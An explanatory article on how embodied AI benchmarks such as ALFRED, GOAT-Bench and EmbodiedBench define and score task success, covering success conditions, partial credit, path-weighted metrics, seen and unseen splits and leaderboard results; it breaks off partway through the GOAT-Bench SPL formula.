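# How embodied AI benchmarks score task success: ALFRED, GOAT-Bench and EmbodiedBench

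## What an embodied benchmark is and how an episode runs

Embodied AI is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents with a body, either a physical robot or a simulated one in a simulated environment. An embodied AI benchmark consists of a fixed set of tasks, an environment to run them in, and a program that checks whether the agent completed each task. In household benchmarks, the environment is a simulated home and the tasks are things a person might ask a domestic robot to do, such as rinsing a mug and putting it in the coffee maker. The main score is usually the share of tasks the agent completes. Researchers use this score to compare agents, so the program's criteria for success matter a good deal.

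Researchers test in simulation mostly for practical reasons. Kolve, Mottaghi and colleagues (2017), in *AI2-THOR*, point out that nobody can take robots into large numbers of different homes, and that a robot in training may damage the furniture or itself. *IQA* (2017), which tests agents that answer questions by exploring a simulated room, also cites time and reproducibility. Khanna, Ramrakhya and colleagues (2024), in *GOAT-Bench*, describe a parallel project that ran a similar navigation task in real houses, where trials took so long that basic questions went unanswered, such as how much an agent's memory helps it. They offer simulated tests as a supplement to real ones.

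Two simulators recur in this field, AI2-THOR and Habitat. AI2-THOR, led by the Allen Institute for AI, is a set of rooms in the Unity game engine whose objects can change state, so an agent can open a microwave or slice a loaf of bread. The survey *Aligning Cyber Space with Physical World* (2024) describes Habitat as Meta's open-source simulator. Habitat renders 3D scans of real buildings at several thousand frames per second (*Habitat*, 2019) and includes a software library for defining tasks and evaluating agents on them.

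### One instruction from start to finish

An episode is one run of an agent on one task, from a fixed starting state until a stopping rule applies. *EmbodiedBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes the record of one episode in AI2-THOR. The agent is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 multimodal model (a language model that also takes images as input). It is told to slice a tomato, heat it in the microwave and place it in the sink.

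The simulator loads a kitchen, with the robot and every object in a set position. The model then receives a picture from the robot's camera and a long text containing the instruction, a numbered list of the actions available in that scene, the rules on when each action is valid, and worked examples from other tasks. The list pairs verbs with objects ("find an apple", "open the fridge"), so it has between 171 and 298 entries, depending on the scene. The model's output describes white cabinets, two copper-coloured pots on the stove and a microwave in the picture, but no knife or tomato.

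Its first action is invalid, so the model has to plan again. This time it writes a plan of twenty actions. The robot finds a knife, picks it up, finds a tomato and slices it. It goes to the sink and puts the knife down, returns for the tomato, carries it to the microwave, opens the door, puts the tomato in, closes the door and switches the microwave on and off. Then it opens the door, takes the tomato out, closes the door, goes back to the sink and puts the tomato down.

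Each of these commands goes through the same cycle. The simulator checks that the action is currently possible (a command to open the microwave fails if the agent is not near it), changes the state of the objects, and renders a new picture, which becomes the agent's next observation. Some agents choose a single action after each observation. Yang and colleagues have the model choose a batch of actions, and they call it again when the batch runs out or an action fails, so these twenty-one steps took only two calls.

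The episode stops when the task succeeds or when the agent has used up its step budget, the maximum number of actions, which is thirty for this kind of household task. It also stops after more than ten invalid actions, or if the model returns an empty plan, treating the task as finished. A program then checks the success condition, which decides whether the episode counts as solved. Here, a slice of tomato must be hot and in the sink. The wasted first action only uses up one step of the budget. The knife can stay at the sink because the instruction includes no requirement for it.

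### High-level and low-level actions

A high-level action, such as "find a knife", is a named skill that the simulator carries out as many small movements. Yang and colleagues write such an action as a sequence, aʰ = [a₁, a₂, …, aₙ], where each element is an action a robot could execute directly. For example, finding a hand towel involves turning by some angle, scanning for the towel and moving towards it.

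A low-level action is a single movement, such as going forward 0.1 m. For a robot arm, it is typically a list of seven numbers. Three give the gripper's displacement, three give its rotation, and the last sets whether the gripper is open or closed.

The boundary between low-level and high-level actions is less firm than the definitions suggest. In ALFRED, an older household benchmark, agents walk one step at a time and turn with separate commands, which are clearly low-level actions. But they also slice an apple with a single command, and Yang and colleagues list ALFRED as a high-level benchmark. Step counts from different benchmarks are therefore not comparable. The tomato task took twenty-one actions with "find" available, while ALFRED's demonstrations, which include the walking, average fifty.

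### What the agent sees and what the check reads

After each action, AI2-THOR returns a camera image and a data record of the current state of the agent and every object it can interact with (Kolve et al.). The agent is supposed to work from the image, while the benchmark checks the success condition against the record.

A programmed check can therefore judge only facts that the simulated world already stores as data, such as which object is a tomato slice, whether it is hot, and what it is resting on or inside. AI2-THOR leaves purely decorative objects out of this data. Kolve and colleagues give the example of a sticky note on the fridge, so a benchmark built on that data could not score an instruction to move the note. Even ordinary words need numerical definitions. AI2-THOR counts an object as "visible" only if it is in the camera's field of view, within 1.5 m of the agent by default,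 and in the path of a ray from the camera, so a mug across the room can appear clearly in the image without counting as visible.

The agent's side of this arrangement has a name, partial observability: the agent never has access to the full state of the home, only to what its camera has shown it so far. Yang and colleagues state it formally as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions under incomplete information. Let sₜ be the complete state of the simulated home at step t, Iₜ the image the agent receives, aₜ its action and L the instruction. The agent's history is

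hₜ = (a₀, I₁, a₁, I₂, …, aₜ₋₁, Iₜ)

and its policy π(aₜ | L, hₜ) gives the probability of each possible next action, given the instruction and that history. The outcome is

rₜ = 1 if sₜ satisfies L, and 0 otherwise.

The policy chooses actions from images, but success depends on the state of the environment. An agent can therefore wrongly conclude that it has succeeded or that it has failed, and its conclusion does not count toward the score. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same separation. An agent can end the episode by declaring the task complete, but the evaluator inspects the output or the environment regardless.

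In practice, the separation is incomplete. The "find" skill works for any object in the scene, even one the camera has never shown, so the simulator must be using its own record of the scene to take the robot there. Information that a robot's own sensors would not supply is called a privileged signal.

### Writing the goal down

Someone has to translate "heat it and place it in the sink" into a test on the data record. Many household benchmarks use PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, a formal language for stating goals and the rules by which actions change the world. A rule lists what must hold before an action and what holds after it. To pick something up, the robot must be near the object, must have nothing in its hand, and must not be reaching into a closed container; afterwards it is holding the object. A goal is a list of conditions on the state. Huang and colleagues give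 the general form for a goal with K conditions g₁ to gₖ and a final state s:

Success = 1 if g₁(s) and g₂(s) and … and gₖ(s) all hold, and 0 otherwise.

A cold slice of tomato in the sink scores zero, exactly like a kitchen that the robot never touched.

These benchmarks are so large that automatic scoring is nearly unavoidable. Running 19 models on EmbodiedBench's 1,128 tasks produces more than 21,000 episodes, far more than anyone would want to watch and judge by hand. A program also applies the same standard to every agent, including any mistakes in that standard. When Yang and colleagues adapted ALFRED's tasks, they found instructions that named a potato where the task concerned a tomato, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail. In the simulator code they started from, the "put down" command sometimes left an object on top of the sink instead of inside it, so a correct action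 led to a failed episode. They fixed both problems, but scores recorded before such a fix include the failures.

### From outcomes to a success rate

The success rate (SR) is the mean of the 0/1 outcomes. For n episodes with outcomes r₁ to rₙ,

SR = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 192 of the 300 household tasks that EmbodiedBench takes from ALFRED, a score of 64.0%. EmbodiedBench also reports a separate score for each of six groups of 50 tasks, where a single episode changes the score by two percentage points.

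Some benchmarks put several goals, or subtasks, into one episode and average over the subtasks, so n can count subtasks rather than episodes. *NavHarness* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates by subtask and by episode for GPT-6 Astra, a current OpenAI model, on GOAT-Bench, where an episode contains five to ten subtasks. The agent completed 83.7% of subtasks, but it completed every subtask in only 36.9% of episodes. If failures fell at random, only about 28% of episodes would have none. The actual share is higher, so the failures evidently cluster in certain episodes.

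### Three benchmarks

Shridhar, Han and colleagues at the University of Washington, Carnegie Mellon University, the Allen Institute for AI and NVIDIA released *ALFRED* as a preprint in 2019 and published it at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2020. The agent follows written instructions for household chores in AI2-THOR, and its score depends on the state in which it leaves the objects. The benchmark was designed to test neural networks that learn from demonstrations, and it includes 8,055 demonstrations with 25,743 instructions written by crowd workers.

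In GOAT-Bench (Khanna et al., 2024), the agent has to find a series of objects in one scanned home in the Habitat simulator. Each goal is given as a category name, a description or a photograph. The benchmark is designed for navigation systems, both networks that learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning) and modular systems that build an explicit map. It measures how efficient the agent's route is as well as whether the agent succeeds.

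A team mainly at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and Northwestern University released EmbodiedBench in 2025. It was the first of the three benchmarks to focus on general multimodal models. It combines four environments, two for household planning with high-level actions, one for navigation and one for moving objects with a robot arm. The preprint covers 19 models, and the version that Yang and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML covers 24.

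Benchmarks that supply training data usually divide their test episodes into seen and unseen splits to distinguish general skill from familiarity with particular rooms or objects. The meaning of "unseen" varies. In ALFRED, it refers to scenes, with 108 used for training and eight others for the unseen test split. In GOAT-Bench, every test home is new, and the splits differ in whether the object categories appeared in training. Success rates can be much lower on unseen splits. One of the first networks Shridhar and colleagues tested on ALFRED completed 4.0% of the seen test tasks and 0.4% of the unseen ones.

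### From trained networks to prompted models

That network had learned to predict the next action in ALFRED's demonstrations and could do nothing else. None of the ALFRED baselines completed as many as 5% of the tasks, while people using a keyboard and mouse completed 91% of the 100 unseen tasks they attempted. The first GOAT-Bench agents were also specialists. Khanna and colleagues trained one for 500 million steps, and their best reinforcement-learning system found 29.5% of the goals from unseen categories.

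Yang and colleagues prompted existing models with the rules and a few examples, without any training, and the best model solved about two thirds of the household planning tasks. Scores have since risen a lot. *Enabling Extensible Embodied Capabilities with Tools* (2026) reports a best average of 0.92 on the tasks from ALFRED for agents that can call external tools. Huang and colleagues, who kept such additions to a minimum, tested ten current models on 157 planning tasks from a range of sources and found success rates from 19.1% to 80.3%.

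The seen and unseen labels mean less for agents built on general models. EmbodiedBench draws its ALFRED tasks from the seen validation split, but a general model may never have trained on those rooms, and outsiders cannot check whether a commercial model did.

Benchmark scores now also depend heavily on the software around the model. Zhao and colleagues ran the same models on GOAT-Bench with and without their harness, a program that keeps maps and search records for the model and checks its reports that it has finished. Without the harness, GPT-6 Astra completed 65.1% of subtasks. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed 43.5% without the harness and 78.3% with it.

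## ALFRED: success as the final state of objects

ALFRED stands for Action Learning From Realistic Environments and Directives. Most of its tasks require the agent to move an object to a new place, and often to change it too, such as by heating a potato or cleaning a towel. Shridhar and colleagues score the state of the room at the end of the episode, regardless of how the agent reached it.

### Tasks, demonstrations and instructions

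ALFRED has seven task types. In Pick & Place, the agent moves one object to a destination, and in Pick Two & Place it moves two of the same kind. In Stack & Place, it puts an object into something portable, such as a spoon into a bowl, and moves the pair. In Clean & Place, Heat & Place and Cool & Place, it cleans an object in the sink, heats it in the microwave or cools it in the fridge before placing it. In Examine in Light, the agent picks up an object and switches on a lamp.

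Shridhar and colleagues filled in these templates with 58 object classes, 26 receptacle classes (such as counters, drawers and sinks) and 120 rooms, split evenly among kitchens, bathrooms, bedrooms and living rooms. They sampled 2,685 combinations, favouring objects and rooms that were still rare in the set, so that an agent would gain little by ignoring the instruction and doing a common task. Each combination has three demonstrations with different starting positions, for a total of 8,055 demonstrations.

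A planning program produced the demonstrations. It had a complete PDDL description of the room, including objects the camera could not see, and searched for a sequence of actions that met the goal. The team abandoned an attempt if the planner found no solution or the simulated robot got stuck, for instance by opening a door onto itself. They then replayed every demonstration to confirm that a perfect agent could repeat it.

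Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, wrote the instructions after the demonstrations were made. They watched a video of each demonstration and wrote a one-sentence goal, then a separate instruction for each segment of the video. At least three workers described each demonstration, and other workers removed descriptions that disagreed with the rest, such as one that mentioned an egg instead of a potato. This produced 25,743 directives, each with a goal and step-by-step instructions.

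Each directive is one episode, and about three episodes share each starting state and goal. The training set has 21,023 directives. The validation set has 820 in seen rooms and 821 in unseen ones, and the test set has 1,533 in seen rooms and 1,529 in unseen ones. The unseen test episodes therefore cover roughly 500 distinct problems in eight rooms, and the unseen validation episodes use only four rooms.

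The agent has 13 actions. Five move it or its camera (forward, turn left, turn right, look up, look down), seven act on objects (pick up, put, open, close, switch on, switch off, slice), and one ends the episode. To act on an object, the agent must also mark the object's pixels in the camera image with a mask, and cannot just name the object. The simulator picks the object in view whose true outline best overlaps the mask, so a rough mask is often good enough.

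### The four conditions for a hot potato slice

Task success is all-or-nothing: every goal condition must hold when the episode ends. Goal-condition success gives partial credit. If episode i has Kᵢ conditions and kᵢ of them hold at the end, the score over n episodes is

GC = (k₁/K₁ + k₂/K₂ + … + kₙ/Kₙ) / n.

Shridhar and colleagues explain both scores with the task "Put a hot potato slice on the counter", which has four conditions:

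1. A potato is sliced.
2. A potato slice is hot.
3. A potato slice is on a counter top.
4. The slice on the counter top is the same one that is hot.

An agent that slices the potato and puts a cold slice on the counter has met the first and third conditions, so its goal-condition success is 2/4, or 50%, and its task success is 0. The fourth condition is needed because slicing produces several pieces. Without it, an agent could pass by leaving one hot slice in the microwave and one cold slice on the counter. The table shows how the definition applies to some possible endings.

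| State at the end of the episode | Conditions met | Goal-condition success | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potato still whole | none | 0% | 0 |
| Cold slice on the counter | 1, 3 | 50% | 0 |
| Hot slice left in the microwave | 1, 2 | 50% | 0 |
| Hot slice in the microwave, cold slice on the counter | 1, 2, 3 | 75% | 0 |
| Hot slice on the counter | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 100% | 1 |

ALFRED tasks have 2.55 conditions on average, so partial credit comes in large steps. The conditions also carry equal weight, although some are far harder to meet than others. Slicing the potato requires finding and picking up a knife first, but it counts as much as setting a slice down on the counter.

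The test matches objects by class, so any potato slice on any counter top will do. One worker who described a potato demonstration wrote that the slice should go in front of the blue plate, but an agent that puts it at the other end of the counter still succeeds. System designers take advantage of this. Qian, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *ESCAPE* that their agent needs to recognise only an object's category and doesn't have to tell one potato from another. Zhai, Sha and Li (2026) discuss in *AtomTree* an instruction about a "white table". The simulator has no such category, so their planner has to infer that the instruction refers to the only table it has seen, which has the class "DiningTable". A high ALFRED score is therefore weak evidence that an agent follows descriptions of colour or exact position, except where they help it find the right class of object.

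### Efficiency and the limits on an episode

An agent that wanders around the kitchen for ten minutes and then heats the potato gets full marks for task success. The path-weighted score takes account of the extra actions. For a score s, which can be task success or goal-condition success, it is

p = s × L* / max(L*, L),

where L* is the number of actions in the expert demonstration and L is the number the agent took. Suppose the expert needed 50 actions. An agent that succeeds in 100 scores 1 × 50/100 = 0.5, and one that succeeds in 40 scores 1 × 50/50 = 1, since the maximum in the denominator rules out any bonus for beating the expert. An agent that meets half the conditions in 80 actions scores 0.5 × 50/80, or about 0.31.

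L* is a demanding reference because the planner has the location of every object. It never opens a cupboard to see what is inside, and it takes the shortest path between two places. An agent with only a camera has to search, and the formula lowers its score for searching even when it searches sensibly. However, L* may not be the minimum, because the planner uses heuristic search, which finds a workable plan quickly without proving that no shorter one exists. Shridhar and colleagues say that the demonstrations are not guaranteed to be optimal.

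Failed episodes add nothing to path-weighted task success, so dividing it by the plain success rate gives the average of L*/max(L*, L) over the successful episodes. Qian and colleagues call this ratio the efficiency factor. It is 0.94 for people (85.8/91.0) and 0.77 for ESCAPE in unseen rooms with step-by-step instructions. ABP, a system from 2021, had a success rate of 44.55% in seen rooms but a path-weighted score of 3.88%. Its ratio was 0.09, so its successful runs took on average more than ten times as many actions as the expert.

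When applied to goal-condition success, path weighting can favor agents that stop early. An agent that meets one easy condition and then stops has a small L, so it keeps all of its partial credit. It can get a higher path-weighted score than an agent that meets the same condition and keeps trying to finish the task.

An episode also ends if the agent exceeds 1,000 steps or has more than 10 failed actions, such as walking into a wall or trying to pick up a countertop. The step limit is generous, at about twenty times the length of an average demonstration, but the failure limit is much tighter for an agent with poor masks or a poor map. The Embodied AI Workshop's *Generalist Language Grounding Agents Challenge* (2023) lists the same limits in its rules.

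### What partial credit meant for the first agents

The first agents learned to copy the expert's next action, and they completed almost no tasks. The agent that did best in seen rooms also learned to estimate its progress through the task. In unseen test rooms, it succeeded in 0.4% of episodes, or about six out of 1,529.

The human success rate of 91% comes from five people who each did 20 tasks, after some practice, with the same actions and limits as the networks. They met 94.5% of the goal conditions. In a sample of 100, chance could move the success rate by several points either way, so 91% is an approximate ceiling. Some of the nine failures may also come from faulty directives like those Yang and colleagues later corrected.

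Shridhar and colleagues also trained a network that received no instructions and another that received no images. Neither completed more than 0.2% of the tasks on any split, but both met between 3.9% and 6.8% of the goal conditions, depending on the split. The network without instructions had learned to interact with familiar objects, and some of those interactions happened to be part of the task. The network without images could follow the written directions for walking, and it had memorised masks for objects that usually appear in the middle of the picture, such as microwaves.

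An agent can score about 7% on partial credit without knowing what it has been asked to do. In unseen test rooms, the network without instructions met 6.6% of the conditions. The network that did best in seen rooms met 7.0%, so its partial credit in unseen rooms is hardly evidence of any understanding. The difference was larger in seen rooms, where it met 9.4% and the network without instructions met 5.0%.

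Some of that floor could come from conditions that already hold when the episode begins. Shridhar and colleagues report that an agent choosing actions and masks at random scores 0% on every split. If this figure includes goal conditions, conditions met at the start must be very rare, but they do not specify which score they mean. Their examples suggest that a condition can be met at the start. In one, the expert takes a cloth from a shelf, washes it and puts it back on a shelf. If the cleaning test has the same form as the heating test, with "a cloth is on a shelf" as one of its conditions, that condition is true before the agent moves.

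In another example, the task is to put a chilled slice of lettuce on the counter, and the lettuce is already there. Slicing it there should meet two of the four conditions at once, without the agent carrying anything. Running an agent that stops immediately would measure how much credit an agent gets from the starting states alone.

The floor matters less for today's agents, but goal-condition success is still easy to misread because every solved episode counts as 100% in the average. With step-by-step instructions, ESCAPE completes 60.79% of the unseen test tasks and meets 68.60% of the goal conditions. The 7.81-point difference must come from the 39.21% of episodes that failed, so the agent met only about 20% of the conditions in those episodes on average. ESCAPE therefore tends either to finish a task or to accomplish little of it, which is not apparent from the overall score. The corresponding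 figure for people in failed episodes is 39%, though it rests on just nine failures.

### Testing one sub-goal at a time

A whole-task failure does not show which part went wrong. Shridhar and colleagues therefore ran a second evaluation on the validation set. They divided each demonstration into an average of 7.5 sub-goals, such as walking to the potato or slicing it. To test one sub-goal, they forced the agent to repeat the expert's actions up to that point and then let it continue alone, so earlier mistakes could not affect the result.

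The table gives the path-weighted scores, in percent, for the network with both kinds of progress estimate.

| Sub-goal | Seen rooms | Unseen rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Go to a place | 51 | 22 |
| Pick up | 32 | 21 |
| Put down | 81 | 46 |
| Cool | 88 | 92 |
| Heat | 85 | 89 |
| Clean | 81 | 57 |
| Slice | 25 | 12 |
| Switch on | 100 | 32 |

Heating scores almost 90% because the expert has already done the difficult part, leaving the agent in front of the microwave with the food in its hand. The agent then follows the same routine for any food, on an appliance that looks much the same in every kitchen. A network given no instructions scores 86% on heating in unseen rooms.

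A rough calculation connects these numbers with the whole-task results. To heat an egg and put it on a table, an agent must go to the egg, pick it up, go to the microwave, heat the egg, go to the table and put the egg down. Multiplying the scores for seen rooms gives

0.51³ × 0.32 × 0.85 × 0.81 ≈ 0.029,

or about 3%. The network's measured success on Heat & Place tasks in seen validation rooms was 1.9%. (The sub-goal scores include a penalty for extra steps, and the failures are unlikely to be independent, so the close match is partly luck.) A potato slice requires a knife as well, which brings the number of sub-goals to eleven, and the same multiplication gives about 0.05%.

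More recent work has achieved high scores on ALFRED tasks by doing some of these steps for the agent. *Environmental Understanding Vision-Language Model for Embodied Agent* (Bang, Bae and colleagues, 2026) reports 85.78% success on 429 tasks based on those of ALFWorld, a benchmark derived from ALFRED. In its tests, the agent is given the list of sub-goals, and navigation follows the expert's actions. The agent has to choose the interactions and locate the objects in the image. The paper lists the human score of 91% in the same table, but the people in the original study had to navigate and plan for themselves.

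### Scores since 2020

Teams run their agents on their own computers and submit files of the recorded actions to the ALFRED leaderboard, where the server replays them in the simulator and calculates the scores. The rules limit each team to one submission every seven days and restrict what the agent may receive from the simulator during a test. The main ranking is by success in unseen rooms because models tend to memorise the rooms they trained in, as *One Step at a Time* (2022) explains.

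The first public challenge raised success in unseen rooms from 0.4% to 4.5% after 17 submissions, according to ALFRED's challenge page. Van-Quang Nguyen and Takayuki Okatani of Tohoku University won. Their next system, built with Masanori Suganuma and described in *Look Wide and Interpret Twice* (2021), completed 41.2% of the heating tasks in seen validation rooms and 9.6% in unseen ones. For tasks with two objects, the figures were 21.8% and 1.1%. These gaps show how much the system relied on memorisation.

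The table shows test success from then on, in percent. "With steps" means the agent received the step-by-step instructions, and "goal only" means it received only the one-sentence goal. Most figures for older systems come from the comparison by Qian and colleagues.

| System | Year | Seen, with steps | Unseen, with steps | Unseen, goal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First baseline | 2020 | 4.0 | 0.4 | – |
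| E.T. | 2021 | 38.4 | 8.6 | – |
| ABP | 2021 | 44.6 | 15.4 | – |
| FILM | 2022 | 27.7 | 26.5 | 24.5 |
| Prompter | 2022 | 51.2 | 45.3 | 41.5 |
| CAPEAM | 2023 | 51.8 | 46.1 | 43.7 |
| DISCO | 2024 | 59.5 | 56.5 | 54.7 |
| ThinkBot | 2025 | 62.7 | 57.8 | – |
| ESCAPE | April 2026 | 65.1 | 60.8 | 56.0 |
| RePlan-Bot | May 2026 | 52.1 | 47.6 | 44.8 |
| AtomTree | October 2026 | – | – | 41.2 |

The seen-unseen gap shrank most with FILM. E.T. and ABP, like the first baseline, were networks that mapped images and words directly to actions, and they did far better in seen rooms. FILM splits the instruction into sub-goals and builds a map of the room as it explores. Its success rate was lower than E.T.'s in seen rooms but three times as high in unseen ones, which cut the gap from 30 points to about one. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) attributes the better generalisation to maps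 combined with planners and separate modules for separate skills. By then the best agent succeeded on 40% of tasks in seen rooms and 36% in unseen ones.

An experiment with ESCAPE supports this explanation. When Qian and colleagues removed the component that carries the agent's map from one step to the next, success fell from 62.3% to 42.8% in seen validation rooms and from 61.3% to 27.2% in unseen ones. A network can apparently make up for part of a missing map with what it learned about the room in training, which it can't do in a new room.

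"Unseen" refers only to the rooms. The test tasks belong to the same seven types as the training tasks, and some systems exploit this. Zhai and colleagues note that FILM and Prompter rely on handwritten action sequences for particular task types. ESCAPE uses FILM's module for interpreting instructions. Success in unseen rooms is therefore good evidence that an agent can find and handle familiar kinds of objects in a new place, but little evidence that it can plan a new type of task.

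Most systems that report results both with and without step-by-step instructions score two to five points higher with them in unseen rooms. The first networks depended on the instructions almost entirely. One that received only the goal completed 0.1% of the test tasks in seen rooms, and one that received only the instructions completed 2.7%.

ESCAPE's results, 65.09% in seen rooms and 60.79% in unseen ones, appear to be the highest published. Its lead over ThinkBot in unseen rooms is three points, and differences of that size should be treated with caution. *RePlan-Bot* (Gong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), whose agent is built on CAPEAM, reports 43.17% for a rerun of CAPEAM, compared with the published 46.11%. The paper claims state-of-the-art performance, but its comparison of agents with step-by-step instructions omits DISCO and ThinkBot, which both score higher. It also reports identical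 path-weighted scores for unseen rooms in both settings, which looks like a copying error.

Validation scores are an even less certain guide, because the unseen validation set covers only four rooms. Kim, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) set a record on that set, but the model they selected by this score then underperformed.

AtomTree uses a general language model, DeepSeek-V3, that had no training on ALFRED demonstrations, and it performs slightly better in unseen test rooms (41.20%) than in seen ones (39.92%). The program around the model makes a large difference here too. The model completed 14.0% of the unseen validation tasks when it simply chose one action after another, and 42.4% when it had a tree of sub-goals, a record of what it had seen and done, and a way to revise the plan after a failure. The record helped a great deal, because without it the planner would wash a lettuce, reach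 the sub-goal "put the washed lettuce into the refrigerator", and start washing again.

Zhai and colleagues also analysed the failures of FLARE, a 2025 planner that prompts a language model with a few examples. When the expert's plan had more than seven steps, planning errors caused 68.7% of the failures. For shorter plans they caused 38.9%, about the same share as failed interactions. Planners of this kind now fail at long tasks mostly because of planning errors, whereas in 2020 the main obstacles were walking to the right place and picking things up.

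These scores do not show what the newest general models could do under the original rules. DeepSeek-V3 dates from late 2024, and developers now mostly test general models on adapted versions of the tasks. EB-ALFRED, the version in EmbodiedBench, has a "find" skill that removes most of the walking and searching. *AgentSpec* (2026) uses seven ALFRED tasks, one of each type, and gives the agent 200 steps and a list of the objects visible within 1.5 m. Results from either version do not belong in the table above. The ALFRED leaderboard is also less active than it was. Ai2 announced on its *Leaderboards* page that its general leaderboard site would take no new submissions after mid-May 2025, and ALFRED's page has instructions for teams to submit their files by email.

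### What happens before the final state

Testing the final state has a clear advantage over comparing the agent's actions with the expert's. An agent can heat a potato in many reasonable ways, and it does not lose credit for choosing a different one from the expert's. For the same reason, Shridhar and colleagues warn that a network's error in predicting the expert's actions is an unreliable guide to how many tasks it will complete.

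The disadvantage is that the test does not cover anything outside the goal conditions. An agent asked for a hot potato slice can cut up every apple and loaf in the kitchen, leave the tap running and the fridge open, and still succeed. Slicing cannot be undone in the simulator and would waste food in a real home, but it affects the result only if the task needed one of those objects whole. Some early networks heated the same egg in the microwave several times, which also does not affect success.

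The other measures account for a little of this. Path weighting penalises unnecessary actions, but only by their number, so slicing an apple when the task doesn't require it lowers the score as much as one unnecessary turn. The limit on failed actions stops an agent that keeps bumping into things, but the first ten collisions do not lower its success rate.

The final state is also an imperfect measure of the activity that some instructions describe. One of the Examine in Light goals is to read a book by lamp light. In the demonstration, the robot completes the task by picking up the book, walking to the night stand and turning on the lamp.

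The server replays every step in the action files that teams submit, so it could score what happens during the task. But the leaderboard reports only task success, goal-condition success and their path-weighted versions.

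## GOAT-Bench: success as stopping near the right object

The GOAT in GOAT-Bench stands for "Go to Any Thing". The agent can only move around and look, not pick up, open or heat anything, so the benchmark scores where it stops and how far it travelled to get there.

### Five to ten goals in one home

An episode starts with the agent at a random point in a scanned home that is new to it. The agent gets one goal at a time, and receives the next when it has finished with the previous one or run out of actions. Nothing resets between goals, so the agent stays where it is, and what it saw while looking for the first object may help it find the fifth.

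A single episode can mix category names, descriptions and photographs, as in a sequence of seven goals that *Ask to Evolve* (2026) shows. The first is an octagonal mirror near a dresser, and later ones include a picture on a white wall and simply "Find a piano". (The agent in that paper may ask a human for directions, which the original rules do not provide for.)

The simulated agent has the body of Stretch, a wheeled robot 1.41 m tall. At each step it receives a colour image, a depth image, and its position and heading relative to the start. It can move forward 0.25 m, turn 30° left or right, tilt its camera 30° up or down, or call STOP.

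Khanna and colleagues used a program to generate the episodes from scans of real homes with labelled objects, 145 for training and 36 for validation. For each episode, the program sampled the number of goals, then a form and an object for each. It placed the starting point on the same floor as every goal, so the episodes don't test whether agents can move between floors. *Beyond Episodic Recall* (2026) adds a second benchmark in which 288 of 927 episodes require a change of floor.

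Programs also wrote the descriptions. BLIP-2, an image-captioning model, captioned a picture of the object, and ChatGPT combined the caption with the positions of neighbouring objects in the picture. This is much cheaper than paying people, but an object's position in a flat picture is a poor guide to its position in a room. Khanna and colleagues' examples include a refrigerator "located on the shelf" and a picture hanging above a bedside cabinet and "below the pillow". Some language goals may therefore be hard for anyone to find. The published results include no human score, so the highest score achievable in practice is unknown.

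### "Unseen" refers to categories

The three validation splits use homes that are new to the agent and differ only in their object categories. The seen split uses categories from the training set, the synonym split uses near-synonyms of training categories (such as "sofa" for "couch"), and the unseen split uses categories absent from training. Each split has ten episodes per home. Nearly all later papers report results on the unseen split, which has 360 episodes and 2,669 subtasks.

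In the lists that GOAT-Bench draws on, the unseen categories are ordinary objects such as mirrors, pillows, pianos and refrigerators, and the training categories include "icebox", another word for refrigerator. The first agents did about as well on unseen categories as on familiar ones. The best agent, the Skill Chain, found 29.2% of the goals on the seen split and 29.5% on the unseen split. In ALFRED, where "unseen" means new rooms, the first baseline's success rate fell to a tenth of its rate in familiar rooms.

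The Skill Chain has one network for each of the three forms of goal, and testing them separately helps explain the result. With category names, success fell from 32.5% on familiar categories to 15.7% on the hardest new ones, but with photographs it fell only from 48.2% to 45.3%. A network can match a photograph without having learned the object's name. The distinction between familiar and new categories means even less for today's general models, which have certainly encountered common objects such as refrigerators in training.

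### Stopping within a metre

Khanna and colleagues state the success condition in one sentence. A subtask succeeds if the agent calls STOP within 1 m Euclidean distance of the current goal object, using at most 500 actions for that subtask. If xₜ is the agent's position when it calls STOP at step t, and g is the position of the object, then

S = 1 if t ≤ 500 and ‖xₜ − g‖ ≤ 1 m, and 0 otherwise.

The budget is generous, since 500 forward moves cover 125 m. *AnyGoal* (James, Fernando and colleagues, 2026) reports that successful subtasks in its tests took 83 steps on average. To succeed, the agent has to call STOP near the object, not just pass it.

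Euclidean distance is measured in a straight line, even through walls, so an agent in a hallway, 60 cm from a wardrobe in the bedroom next door, satisfies the condition as written. The agent does not have to face the object or have it in view. The team considered visibility only when selecting goals, requiring each object to fill at least 5% of the image from some viewpoint within 1 m of it.

The rule can also be too strict. Khanna and colleagues do not specify which point on the object the metre is measured from. If it is measured from the centre, a robot with a 17 cm radius standing right beside a two-metre-wide bed is at least 1.17 m away and fails.

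It is less clear whether everyone applies this rule. Khanna and colleagues repeat the 1 m threshold and the 500-action limit in the README of the released code. But the code builds on Habitat, whose standard distance measure is geodesic, the length of the shortest walkable path, according to AI Habitat's *DistanceToGoalMeasurementConfig class*. Habitat's standard success measure uses that distance, according to AI Habitat's *Success class*, so a straight-line rule would need its own setting.

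Later papers differ on the success criterion. *CGFM-Nav* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the official threshold as 0.25 m from a valid viewpoint of the target. Zhao and colleagues also measure from a viewpoint. James and colleagues and *HIMM* (2026) use 1 m from the object.

The two versions can give different results for the same run. Under a viewpoint rule, the agent in the hallway would normally fail, because the wardrobe is visible only from the bedroom. But if viewpoints lie up to 1 m from the object, an agent could stop 1.25 m away and still pass. Neither rule is always stricter, and the choice of rule alone could explain a difference of a few points between papers. Scoring one set of recorded runs under both rules would show how much the choice matters.

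It is also ambiguous which object counts. James and colleagues accept any instance of the goal, which makes sense for "find a chair" in a home with twelve chairs, but the original wording refers to the current goal instance. When the goal is a description or a photograph, only one object is right, and stopping at an identical chair fails if that chair is more than a metre from the one in the picture.

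### A score for the route

Success rate ignores how long the agent wandered. GOAT-Bench therefore also reports SPL, success weighted by path length, which Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018) proposed in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*. Two of those authors, Devendra Singh Chaplot and Roozbeh Mottaghi, later worked on GOAT-Bench. For n subtasks,

SPL = (1/n) × Σ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ / max(ℓᵢ, pᵢ),

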